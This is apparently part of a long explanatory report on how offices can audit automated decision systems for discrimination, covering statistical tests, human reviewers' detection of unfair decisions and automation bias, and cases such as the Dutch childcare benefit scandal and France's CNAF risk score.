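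The study does not show that any employer broke the law. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but the employer may be able to defend the selection method. The researchers also had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs. More than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. The researchers therefore expect their totals to be too low, partly because they had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race. The rates could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

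American guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so the results for each job are the relevant ones. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, is less clear. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. An employer could therefore rely on an audit that found no problem, even if the tool has an adverse impact on applicants for that employer's jobs.

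Separate results are less precise because each rests on fewer people. Suppose an employer has 20 jobs, each with 100 applicants from each group, and every job selects 15% of one group and 20% of the other. The gap in each job is less than one standard error. If the team calculates the gap within each job and then averages the 20 gaps, the result is still five points, but it is now more than four standard errors. Averaging within jobs avoids the distortions that arise when groups apply for different jobs, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so the team needs the separate results as well.

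The pymetrics data also let the researchers follow applicants across several employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would be about 3%. A more careful comparison in the study, using each position's own rejection rate, also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. To detect this pattern, a review team has to sample people and pull every decision about each of them, rather than sample individual decisions.

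### Checking again every month

If a system is fair, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, because 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. If the team instead adds each month's cases to the earlier ones and tests the growing total, the chance over twelve tests is about 20%, and it keeps rising with each further test.

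Testing many groups or jobs at once causes the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues flagged 136 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants before correcting for this, and 82 after. Their correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance. With 20 comparisons, the strongest result must pass a test at the 0.25% level, the second at 0.5%, the third at 0.75%, and so on. The team flags every result down to the last one that passes. On average, no more than about 5% of the flags will then be false. The researchers add that the uncorrected list may matter just as much for enforcement, since an agency can investigate further before it accuses anyone.

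Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, are simple enough for a small office. The team plots one figure each month and investigates when it is more than three standard errors from its expected value. Suppose the benefits office receives 400 claims a month from people under 30 and normally holds 25% of them. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the limits are 18.5% and 31.5%. If nothing changes, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3% a month, or 3% a year.

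The wide limits make the chart slow to detect small changes. If the true rate rises to 30%, each month's observed rate has only about a one in four chance of crossing the limit. Like other drift alarms, a chart centred on the past average misses long-standing unfairness, so the office should also chart the gap between the groups, centred on the gap it is prepared to accept.

**Tests by betting.** Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that stays valid however often the team looks. They imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. A simplified version for the benefits office works like this:

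1. The sceptic starts with €1. The office pairs each young claimant with an older one.
2. Before seeing each pair, the sceptic stakes a fifth of the money on the young claimant doing worse.
3. If the system held only the young claimant's payment, the money grows by a fifth. If it held only the older claimant's, the money shrinks by a fifth. If it treated them alike, nothing changes.
4. The alarm goes off when the sceptic has €20.

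If the system holds payments equally often in both groups, the bets break even on average, and the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most one in 20, so the office can check the balance after every pair and stop at any time.

At the invented office's hold rates of 25% and 12.5%, 160 pairs will include, on average, 35 in which the system held only the young claimant's payment and 15 in which it held only the older claimant's. The sceptic then has 1.2³⁵ × 0.8¹⁵, or about €21. With 100 young claimants a week, reaching that sum takes less than two weeks, although an unlucky run could take much longer. The stricter fairness monitor described earlier needed about 2,550 pairs, partly because that calculation used the crudest correction for repeated looks. The sceptic also benefited from betting on the right group from the start. In the full method, the sceptic begins with a stake of zero and adjusts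 it after each pair, so the test works whichever group does worse.

Chugg and colleagues extend the test to samples in which some cases were more likely to be selected than others, and to systems or populations that change during the test. The team can also test whether the gap exceeds an accepted limit instead of zero. To watch several groups at once, it can run a separate bet for each and average the winnings. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that this is valid even when the comparisons overlap. With ten bets, the alarm goes off when the average reaches €20, so one winning bet has to reach nearly €200 if the other nine have lost almost everything.

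The guarantee depends on assumptions that may fail when cases arrive in clusters, for example when one employer's payroll error leads the system to hold 50 payments on the same day. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied tests of this kind to real streams of forecasts. A set of replacement detectors, designed to limit the rate of false alarms, went off in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends first running any such monitor on clean data and counting the alarms. For clean data, an office could use cases from a period that reviewers have already examined closely and found sound.

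A monitor should also distinguish a failing model from a month with worse outcomes overall. In a recession more borrowers default, even if a bank's model still ranks them correctly by risk. The monthly test in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes the total number of defaults as given and checks whether they fell on the borrowers the model's scores predicted. A general rise in defaults therefore doesn't set it off.

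Collecting more data does not help if the team has the wrong idea of what a fair result looks like. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* simulated cities that treated people fairly but whose results varied between places for legitimate reasons. A test that ignored those reasons wrongly flagged 11% of the cities in samples of 400, 16.4% in samples of 800 and 21.4% in samples of 1,600. A test that allowed for them wrongly flagged about 5% at every sample size.

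### Small groups and overlapping identities

Some groups are too small for any statistical test to establish that a system discriminates against them. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues calculated this limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025). If a system refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals for the result to be significant. If it refuses 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. An employer that rejects 90% of applicants would have a 12% chance of rejecting all 20 applicants of one national origin even if it treated them like everyone else.

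A fixed limit on the size of a gap doesn't solve this. In a group of 20, one extra wrongful hold raises the rate by five points, so an office with a five-point limit would flag a gap because of a single case. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that standard measures often flag noise in small combined groups, while fixed limits miss real gaps in large groups.

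Combining traits soon produces groups this small. Two sexes, five age bands, six origins and a yes or no for parenthood make 120 combinations. Amsterdam's 1,600 pilot applications would have averaged about 13 people per combination, with one or two wrongful flags in each at the assumed rate of 10%. Testing all 120 combinations at the 5% level would produce about six false alarms by chance. On these numbers, the city could have detected bias against one of the combinations Hans de Zwart had warned about only if the bias was extreme.

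Medical data sets have the same problem. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for checking clinical risk models, examined 78 subgroups of patients. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. In its simulations, even 8,000 patients per group gave only a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and no subgroup was that large. It recommends calculating the smallest gap that each comparison could detect:

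smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of relevant cases in the smaller group, and 2.8 again corresponds to the 5% level and 80% power. With an error rate of 10%, the smallest difference the test is likely to detect is about seven points for 308 cases and 22 points for 30. In the group of 30, the system's error rate would have to more than triple before the test was likely to detect the change. A team that publishes "no significant difference" for such a group should also publish the 22-point figure.

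Testing one trait at a time can miss adverse impact on people with a combination of traits. In the pymetrics data, only 1.75% of positions had an adverse impact on women, but 8.5% had one on Black women. Those positions received 44% of all applications from Black women. The figures for Black women may be partly an artefact, because each comparison is with whichever of many small groups had the highest selection rate, and that rate tends to rise by chance as the number of groups grows. Still, a team that compared only women with men would have found very little adverse impact.

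The team can enlarge a small group by combining several years of data, provided the system has not changed, or by asking the provider to add data from other cities. Merging it with other groups is riskier, because a category such as "all women with a migration background" may contain one group the system treats badly and another it treats well, and the total will hide both. If the group has only 13 members, it may be best to read all 13 files. This can uncover an individual violation, though it can't establish a disparity.

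## What reviewers notice when they read single cases

When two reviewers read the same 200 payment holds, one may object to 5 and the other to 40. The second reviewer may be better at recognising unfair decisions, or may just be quicker to object.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these explanations using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, such as a quiet tone. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well she can tell unfair decisions from fair ones. Her "response bias" is how much evidence of unfairness she needs before she objects. "Threshold" is a clearer term here, because "bias" could be mistaken for bias against a group.

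### What the error rates mean for 10,000 cases

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 decisions, 1% of which are unfair. They catch 60% of the unfair decisions and mistakenly object to 5% of the fair ones:

unfair decisions caught = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 60

fair decisions objected to = 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 495

Only 60 of the 555 objections (11%) are right, and 40 unfair decisions get through. The reviewers still narrow the search, since one in nine of the decisions they object to is unfair, compared with one in 100 of all decisions. A manager who sees only that nine in ten objections are wrong may think the reviewers are wasting everyone's time.

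The theory combines the two rates into one figure for sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(share of unfair decisions caught) − z(share of fair decisions objected to)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64. These reviewers therefore have a sensitivity of about 1.9. A reviewer who could not tell fair from unfair would object to both equally often and score 0. With a sensitivity of 1.9, a team can get any of the following results just by changing its threshold:

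| Threshold | Unfair decisions caught, of 100 | Fair decisions objected to, of 9,900 | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: object only when sure | 33 | 99 | 25% |
| Medium | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| Low: object when in doubt | 85 | 1,980 | 4% |

The team needs higher sensitivity to catch more unfair decisions without raising more false alarms. At a sensitivity of 2.9, it would catch about 90 of the 100 unfair decisions with the same 495 false alarms.

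The right threshold depends on what happens after an objection. If each one leads to a ten-minute second look, 555 objections take about 93 hours, or an hour and a half for each unfair decision found. That seems worth the time when the unfair decision is a stopped rent payment. If an objection automatically reverses the decision, the reviewers also overturn 495 fair decisions, which could be dangerous in medicine or child protection.

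Langer and colleagues add that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. One reviewer may think it fair to hold the payment of anyone who misses an interview, while another would make an exception for a claimant who was in hospital. The office can't tell which reviewer has missed something until it decides which of them is right. It should settle such questions in writing before reviewers start reading cases.

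### Reviewers find the bias they expect

*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to this kind of review, although the decisions supposedly came from a panel of supervisors and not from an AI system. Under the company's rule, an employee deserved a pay rise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. Participants weren't told the rule but learned it by predicting decisions and then seeing the actual ones, until they got 18 out of 20 right. Then they read 256 decisions, each with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged any that might be biased and needed a closer look. In the first study, with 247 participants, 64 of the decisions broke the rule, either by refusing a woman a rise she deserved or by giving a man one he didn't.

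The participants' average sensitivity was 1.66. At their usual threshold, that corresponds to flagging about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones. If only 1% of 10,000 decisions were unjust, reviewers with those rates would object to about 1,700 decisions and be right about 75 of them.

Participants flagged refusals more readily than awards, whether or not the decision was just. In the first study, they would have flagged roughly 83% of unjust refusals but only 66% of unjust awards, along with 24% of just refusals and 11% of just awards. They were almost equally able to tell just from unjust decisions of either kind, so the difference came from a lower threshold for flagging refusals. In hiring, this means reviewers will tend to overlook undeserved selections, which contribute to a disparity just as wrongful rejections do.

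Participants were also quicker to flag a decision that fitted a familiar stereotype, such as refusing a woman or rewarding a man. In a second study, this tendency almost disappeared among participants who saw a panel that favoured women, but it did not reverse to match the panel's bias. In another study, the panel assigned employees to two equally respected departments, and its mistakes again depended on the employee's sex. With no stereotype to guide them, participants barely picked up the pattern, even after 256 cases.

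Reading cases one by one is a poor way to find a disparity that nobody expects. In Amsterdam's pilot, a reviewer looking for unfairness to migrants could easily have missed the bias against women and Dutch nationals that appeared in the totals.

Real reviewers will often do worse than these participants, who had practised on a single fixed rule and could see every score it used. The participants were also all White, aged 18 to 49 and recruited online, so people with other experiences of discrimination might have different thresholds.

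### Automation bias in teachers and doctors

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong output or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) describes how a precise-looking number, such as "AI content: 87%", can anchor a teacher's judgement before she has assessed the essay in detail. A risk score at the top of a claimant's file could do the same.

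In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts correct a mark less when they think an algorithm gave it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise marked 5 out of 10 and asked for their own mark. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out. It was 8 in one version, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 in the other, which made it too lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithm had.

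Teachers deferred more to a mark when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a colleague, but only when the mark was too harsh. In that case, those who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the correct mark on average, compared with 1.58 for those who believed it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, with averages of 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm.

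The label mattered less than the 22% might suggest. The original mark was three points wrong, and the teachers' marks were still wrong by about 1.5 points or more on average, whoever they were told had given the original. Seeing that mark probably pulled the teachers towards it, though the experiment had no group that saw the exercise without a mark. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Their evidence is weak, because the teachers answered the questions about competence after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both versions.

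A reviewer may also fail to notice that a system has stopped working properly. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They read beforehand that the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers made it steadily worse. Its advice was correct for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

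The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. On the first ten sounds they did worse than the AI alone, and on the rest they did worse than people who judged the same sounds without help. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes.

For the last ten sounds, the AI always chose the wrong one of two possible answers, so every correct answer contradicted it. Participants contradicted it nearly six times out of ten, yet most never reported that it was failing. People can correct single outputs without keeping track of how often they do it.

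Software can keep that count. Given the accuracy figures, participants disagreed with the AI about at most 29% of the first ten sounds, compared with 58% of the last ten, so a log of disagreements would have shown the rate at least doubling. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, recommends monitoring such disagreements and regularly testing how well doctors perform without AI.

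The experiment was extreme. A real system would seldom collapse within 40 cases, and in the experiment's last ten cases the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, but a doctor with a patient in the room would have more information than a recording provides.

### When people know that the system is biased

Noticing a fault helps only if the reviewer acts on it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or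 played a game that measured whether they repaid money. One group of professionals had no AI, another had advice from a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality, and a third had advice from a system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they had, and warned those with the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

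The professionals followed the biased system as often as the fair one. They followed neither closely, choosing the applicant it favoured only about 55% of the time even when its grades differed by two points. But the advice still changed whom they favoured overall. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither sex, and those with the biased system favoured men. The fair system did not remove the bias by nationality.

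Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were reluctant to follow algorithms and did not show automation bias. They also write that people followed the biased system more often when it matched their own preferences. Their results do not clearly support the second claim, because personal preferences influenced choices about as much when people used either system as when they used none.

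Participants also had a financial reason to ignore the warning. Professionals earned more if the applicant they picked did well, and most would have earned significantly more by following either system completely. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people can detect bias. It suggests that a warning isn't enough when people earn more by discriminating, and follow-up interviews with 13 participants support this. Those interviewed put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

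Bias is harder to recognise when it works through a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's sex, while others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Some also saw a chart of how much each detail contributed to the model's prediction.

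In each batch of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. A difference of one person is too small to reveal a bias reliably, so participants needed other evidence. The chart helped them notice the unfairness when it listed sex as an input, but not when it listed the university. The chart also made them more likely to accept the model's biased predictions, whichever detail it listed, and people who recognised the bias still made less fair decisions.

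Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men. Some also learned which universities had mostly female students. When the bias worked through the university, participants became better at recognising the unfairness if they received both facts, or the first fact and the chart. They also predicted on-time repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. So a reviewer who sees that a system marks down graduates of a certain college needs someone to tell her who studies there.

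In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) put information about bias next to each case. Forty-eight people without legal expertise decided whether to grant prisoners parole under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a display of how ethnically biased the AI was. The researchers had adjusted the prisoners' profiles so that criminal history was unrelated to race or sex. With the display, people showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone.

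Most of that improvement may have come from the advice, which was balanced between the groups. Decisions were only marginally fairer with the display than with the advice alone. The display's bias figures came from a random number generator, so participants could not have used them to find the decisions in which a real system had been unfair. The experiment shows that such a display can influence people, but an office would still have to test whether accurate figures help its reviewers find unfair cases.

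### A success, and what carries over to later review

Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that people do catch automated systems' errors in practice. For example, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether to open an investigation. A technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

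Unlike the people listening to heart sounds, the call staff had evidence that the fault could not affect. They knew what the caller had told them, which the score did not take into account. This suggests that reviewers do better with information that did not pass through the system, but it does not prove that the call staff knew the tool was broken or that they would have recognised discrimination.

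Later reviewers can have more of that information than almost anyone in these experiments. By the time they read a case, the claimant may have appealed, sent in new payslips or explained by phone why she missed an interview. They also don't have to decide before the next case arrives. For both reasons, later reviewers may do better than the experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice suggest.

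Review after release may also be harder because unfair decisions are rarer than in the experiments. In Jakob and colleagues' first study, a quarter of the decisions were unjust, and every mark that the Greek teachers saw was wrong. A reviewer in a real office may read 99 fair decisions for each unfair one. Jakob and colleagues note that people's threshold for detecting something depends on how common they believe it is, so a reviewer who rarely finds a fault will probably demand more evidence before she objects. She will then catch a smaller share of the unfair decisions than the experiments suggest, even before she gets tired.

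An existing answer probably also sways people who review a system after release. The teachers were reviewing a mark that somebody had already given, which is close to what these reviewers do. The experiment with job and loan applicants applies less directly, because a reviewer does not necessarily earn more when the system's answer is accepted.

### Designing the reading task

For the benefits office, the evidence suggests a procedure like this:

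1. The first reader receives a claimant's file without the system's result or score. The batch mixes held and paid claims so that she can't guess the result.
2. She records what she would have decided and why.
3. She then sees the result, the data the system used and any letter it sent, and checks them against the office's written standard.
4. She compares the case with two or three similar claims that the system decided differently.
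5. She records whether she objects, without changing her first answer.
6. A second reader follows the same steps without seeing the first reader's notes.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies.

In the heart-sound experiment, half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's advice. Overall they did no better than the others, and on the last ten sounds they did worse, getting 52% right compared with 65%.

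But these participants could change their answers after seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers scored the final answers. The first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated, and after the first ten sounds they were more accurate than the final ones, so the revisions did the harm. A reviewing office can avoid this by keeping the reviewer's first answer and re-examining any case where it differs from the system's. It should still show the reviewer the system's result and data afterwards, because she cannot find an unlawfully opened medical file or a misleading letter without them.

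If caseworkers make some of the decisions and the system makes others, the office can also hide which of them made each decision until the reader has recorded her view. The teachers' experiment suggests that readers would then defer somewhat less to the system's harsh decisions. Hiding this would also let the office compare the system with its staff on equal terms.

A single file rarely shows how the system treated other people. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which showing people the outcomes of similar cases helped them notice unfair differences. General descriptions of how the model used each input were less useful because they made people more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to think it fair. This is a good reason to give reviewers real claims to compare rather than more charts.

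The office can use the software described earlier to find similar claims or to construct them by changing one detail of a claim. Someone independent of the system's developers should decide what counts as similar. Biewer and colleagues expect their monitor to draw overseers' attention to outputs that need checking, but they have not tested this benefit on people.

The loan experiment gives some support for telling people about a known bias and the proxy behind it. But doing so has a serious drawback if the office also uses reviewers' objections to measure bias. Suppose the system treats young and older claimants equally, with 1% of its decisions unfair in each group. A reviewer who has read that the system is hard on the young may lower her threshold for objecting in their cases from medium to low (see the table above). She will then object to about 21% of the decisions on young claimants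 and 6% of those on older ones, which will look like evidence of a bias that does not exist.

Readers should therefore see the system's results for each group only after they have recorded their objections. The exception is when the office has already established a bias and is searching for more of its victims, because it then wants readers to have a lower threshold for objecting in cases from the affected group. Readers can learn about proxies earlier, such as which colleges have mostly female students, as long as they don't yet see the results for each group.

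How an office presents group figures also affects what people investigate. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) gave 16 participants two versions of a bias report on a model that rated employees. One version listed only the differences the software had flagged as possible biases, with the other figures a click away. The other showed every figure and highlighted the possible biases. Participants often wanted to investigate figures the software had not flagged, but they paid less attention to them when they had the short list. The study was small, but it supports showing the complete table when an office must not miss a group.

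None of these experiments tested a second reader of an AI system's decisions. Daish and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups made more accurate and less socially biased judgements than individuals, but they also cite a warning that close-knit groups may put agreement before accuracy. The second reader should therefore not see the first reader's notes.

The possible gain is large. Take the reviewers who catch 60% of unfair decisions and object to 5% of fair ones, and assume that they make their mistakes independently:

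| Arrangement | Unfair decisions caught, of 100 | Fair decisions objected to, of 9,900 | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60 | 495 | 10,000 |
| Second reader checks only the objections | 36 | 25 | 10,555 |
| Two readers, either can object | 84 | 965 | 20,000 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 65 | 72 | about 21,000 |

Checking only the objections takes little work, but it loses 24 of the 60 unfair decisions that the first reader found. When a third reader settles disagreements, the team catches slightly more unfair decisions than one reader would and cuts the false alarms from 495 to 72. Nearly half of its objections are then right, compared with 11% for one reader.

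Adding real readers would help less, because they share many of the same expectations. If none of them knows that a college mainly admits women, having more of them will not reveal that the college is a proxy for gender. Choosing readers with different knowledge helps, so a caseworker and a lawyer would be a better pair than two caseworkers who trained together.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act makes providers responsible for keeping overseers aware of automation bias, though providers control only some of its causes. The bias also depends on the people and the organisation using the system. Laux and Ruschemeier add that it is hard to prove that automation bias affected a decision when nobody knows what the right decision was.

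Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers judge better when they know an AI system can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that warnings make people less likely to take on a system's bias, but the professionals in Italy and Germany followed a biased system despite being told about the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI. If reviewers object more often after a warning, they may only have lowered their threshold for objecting, without getting better at spotting errors. Benk and Miller (2026) recommend using signal detection theory to separate these effects when judging an interface. An office can do the same with a training course by checking whether objections to fair decisions also rose.

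Feedback may improve sensitivity more than a general warning does. The professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the system's, had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test this, but a reviewing office could easily try it by telling each reader what later investigations and appeals found in the cases they judged, including those they let pass.

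## Findings that come from complaints, courts and outside investigators

Parents, drivers, lawyers and journalists have exposed some of the most damaging failures of automated decision systems, sometimes years after the organisations using them could have found the same faults. Outsiders often know things that an organisation's own reviewers do not. A claimant knows that a letter went to her old address, even if the log shows otherwise, and she has no stake in the system's success.

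### People who complained

The Dutch government tried to detect fraud by using an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefit. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center. The accusations put families into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

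In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority for its harsh treatment of 232 families whose payments it had stopped. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, kept pressing their cases, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws took up the story. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the risk model had used citizenship as an input. An investigator could find evidence of the harsh treatment in the families' files, but needed access to the model to find that input. The 35,000 also include parents whom officials picked out without the algorithm, so the figure measures the harm done by the whole enforcement policy, not just by the model's errors.

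Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center. From 2013 to 2015, the state's computer system could decide that a claimant had committed fraud without a staff member examining the case. The system sent questions to claimants' online accounts, which many people had stopped checking once they found work, and a missing reply could lead to a finding of fraud. Some people first heard of the accusation when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. In the agency's records, these people seemed to have ignored the questions. Lawyers recognised the problem because clients kept coming to them with similar accusations.

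Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the low ratings continued, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers would have noticed, because they lost their income from the app. The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, submitted for them by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association.

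The French data protection authority received the complaint in 2020, as CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* records, and passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026. Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber's description of its policies does not establish what happened to these drivers several years ago.

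Each driver complained of an individual violation, a decision about their livelihood that no person had made. A few well-documented cases could therefore have revealed the practice to anyone at Uber looking for it. The 171 drivers are only those who complained, and the Board's summary does not give the number whose accounts the software suspended.

### Investigators who tested the system themselves

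Complaints are much less likely to reveal a disparity, because a claimant sees only her own result.

In 2023 journalists at Lighthouse Reports examined Rotterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud and found it was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city told them it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, though it could have compared the groups' flag rates at any time. The Pulitzer Center credits the journalists with forcing Rotterdam to suspend the model, although the city's own audit office had warned about possible bias in 2021. Neither organisation's account gives the number of people wrongly investigated.

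Obtaining code and data for such tests took Lighthouse Reports over a year of argument in some of its investigations. Amsterdam cooperated from the start when the journalists examined its Smart Check model, and the method they used could work elsewhere:

1. The journalists requested the documents, code and data under public records law.
2. They designed tests to run on the applicants' records, which data protection law prevented the city from handing over.
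3. The city ran the tests on its own computers.
4. It returned the numbers of right and wrong flags, and of right and wrong decisions not to flag, divided in eight ways, including by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood.
5. The journalists calculated several fairness measures from those totals.

The work took eight months and required the journalists to trust the city, which could have sent them wrong or invented figures. They saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. An investigator who is less sure of an organisation's honesty could ask a statistics office to run the same code on a copy of the data.

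### The dispute over France's benefits score

CNAF, the national fund that pays family and housing benefits in France, gives households a risk score and uses it to choose which ones to check. Each month the algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and produces over 13 million scores, according to the claimants' press release, *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (Syndicat des avocats de France, 2026). The French data protection authority authorised the method in 2010. In 2021 high scores led to 254,158 checks, covering about 1.9% of households on benefits. Nobody has established how many of those checks were unjustified.

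CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. It had also refused to release the code it was using. Fifteen organisations took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. They want the court to ban the algorithm.

The best evidence so far comes from CNAF's own statistics department, which compared the households with the top 5% of scores in 2024 with all households on benefits. CNAF gave the study to its AI ethics committee, which includes some of the claimants. In *Mémoire en observations*, the claimants' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), reports that single mothers, people on low incomes, unemployed people and people from outside the EU each made up a larger share of the top 5% than of all households on benefits. This was true of both the old model and the one that replaced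 it in January 2026.

CNAF published the new model's code on 15 January 2026, and the claimants needed only 15 days to list the details that raise a household's score. Each detail has an odds ratio, a number that multiplies the household's odds. Take a household whose other details give it a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9. (The 10% is invented, but the ratios come from one of the model's two parts.) An adult child over 19 multiplies the odds by 2.1, benefits averaging over €1,400 a month by 2.9, and a partner without work by 1.3:

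1/9 × 2.1 × 2.9 × 1.3 = 0.88, or a risk of about 47%

If the household's income were instead twice the minimum wage, the ratio would be 0.4 and the risk would fall to about 4%.

The two sides disagree about whether a score is a decision. If it is, and it significantly affects people, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions could apply. CNAF argues that calculating a score decides nothing, and the inspectors do not see the number. But their lists put the highest scores first, and according to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, inspectors check nearly every file in the top 1%. The score therefore almost determines whether those households are checked.

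They also disagree about discrimination. CNAF says that the model is bound to select more low-income households than wealthy ones, and that it uses facts already needed to calculate benefits. It adds that choosing households at random would only move the burden onto other people. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replies that using a family's circumstances to select it for a check disadvantages the family, unlike using them to calculate its benefits.

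CNAF also calls its own study unreliable. The study does have a limit, because it compares who gets high scores, not who gets checked needlessly. Single mothers, for example, may get high scores because their benefits are more complicated and contain more mistakes. To show whether some groups are checked needlessly, CNAF would have to publish the results of its checks for each group, along with those of a random sample of other households. The court might still find the model unlawful because of the criteria it uses, whatever the error rates.

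The claimants expected a public hearing in spring 2026 and want the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Readers can check the case's current status under number 498440. CNAF presents its new algorithm as more transparent, and on disclosure it is, since the claimants were still asking for the previous version at the end of January.

Outsiders seem to matter most where an organisation has never looked for faults itself. These cases do not prove that outsiders are generally better at finding faults than internal reviewers. An office that finds a bias and corrects it quietly does not appear in the newspapers, and CNAF's own statisticians did the comparison its opponents now rely on. Outsiders are also slow. Six years passed between the Uber complaint and the fine, so an office should learn what it can from complaints before they reach a court.

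### Turning complaints and appeals into data

An office that records only whether each complaint succeeded cannot tell whether ten successful complaints had ten causes or one. It should give each complaint two reason codes, one for what the person said was wrong and another for what the office found. For the invented benefits office, the codes might include these:

| Reason | Example | How to look for other people affected |
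|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The tax record still showed last year's job | Search for claims that used the same outdated records |
| Missing fact | She missed the interview because she was in hospital | Telephone others whom the system held for missing an interview |
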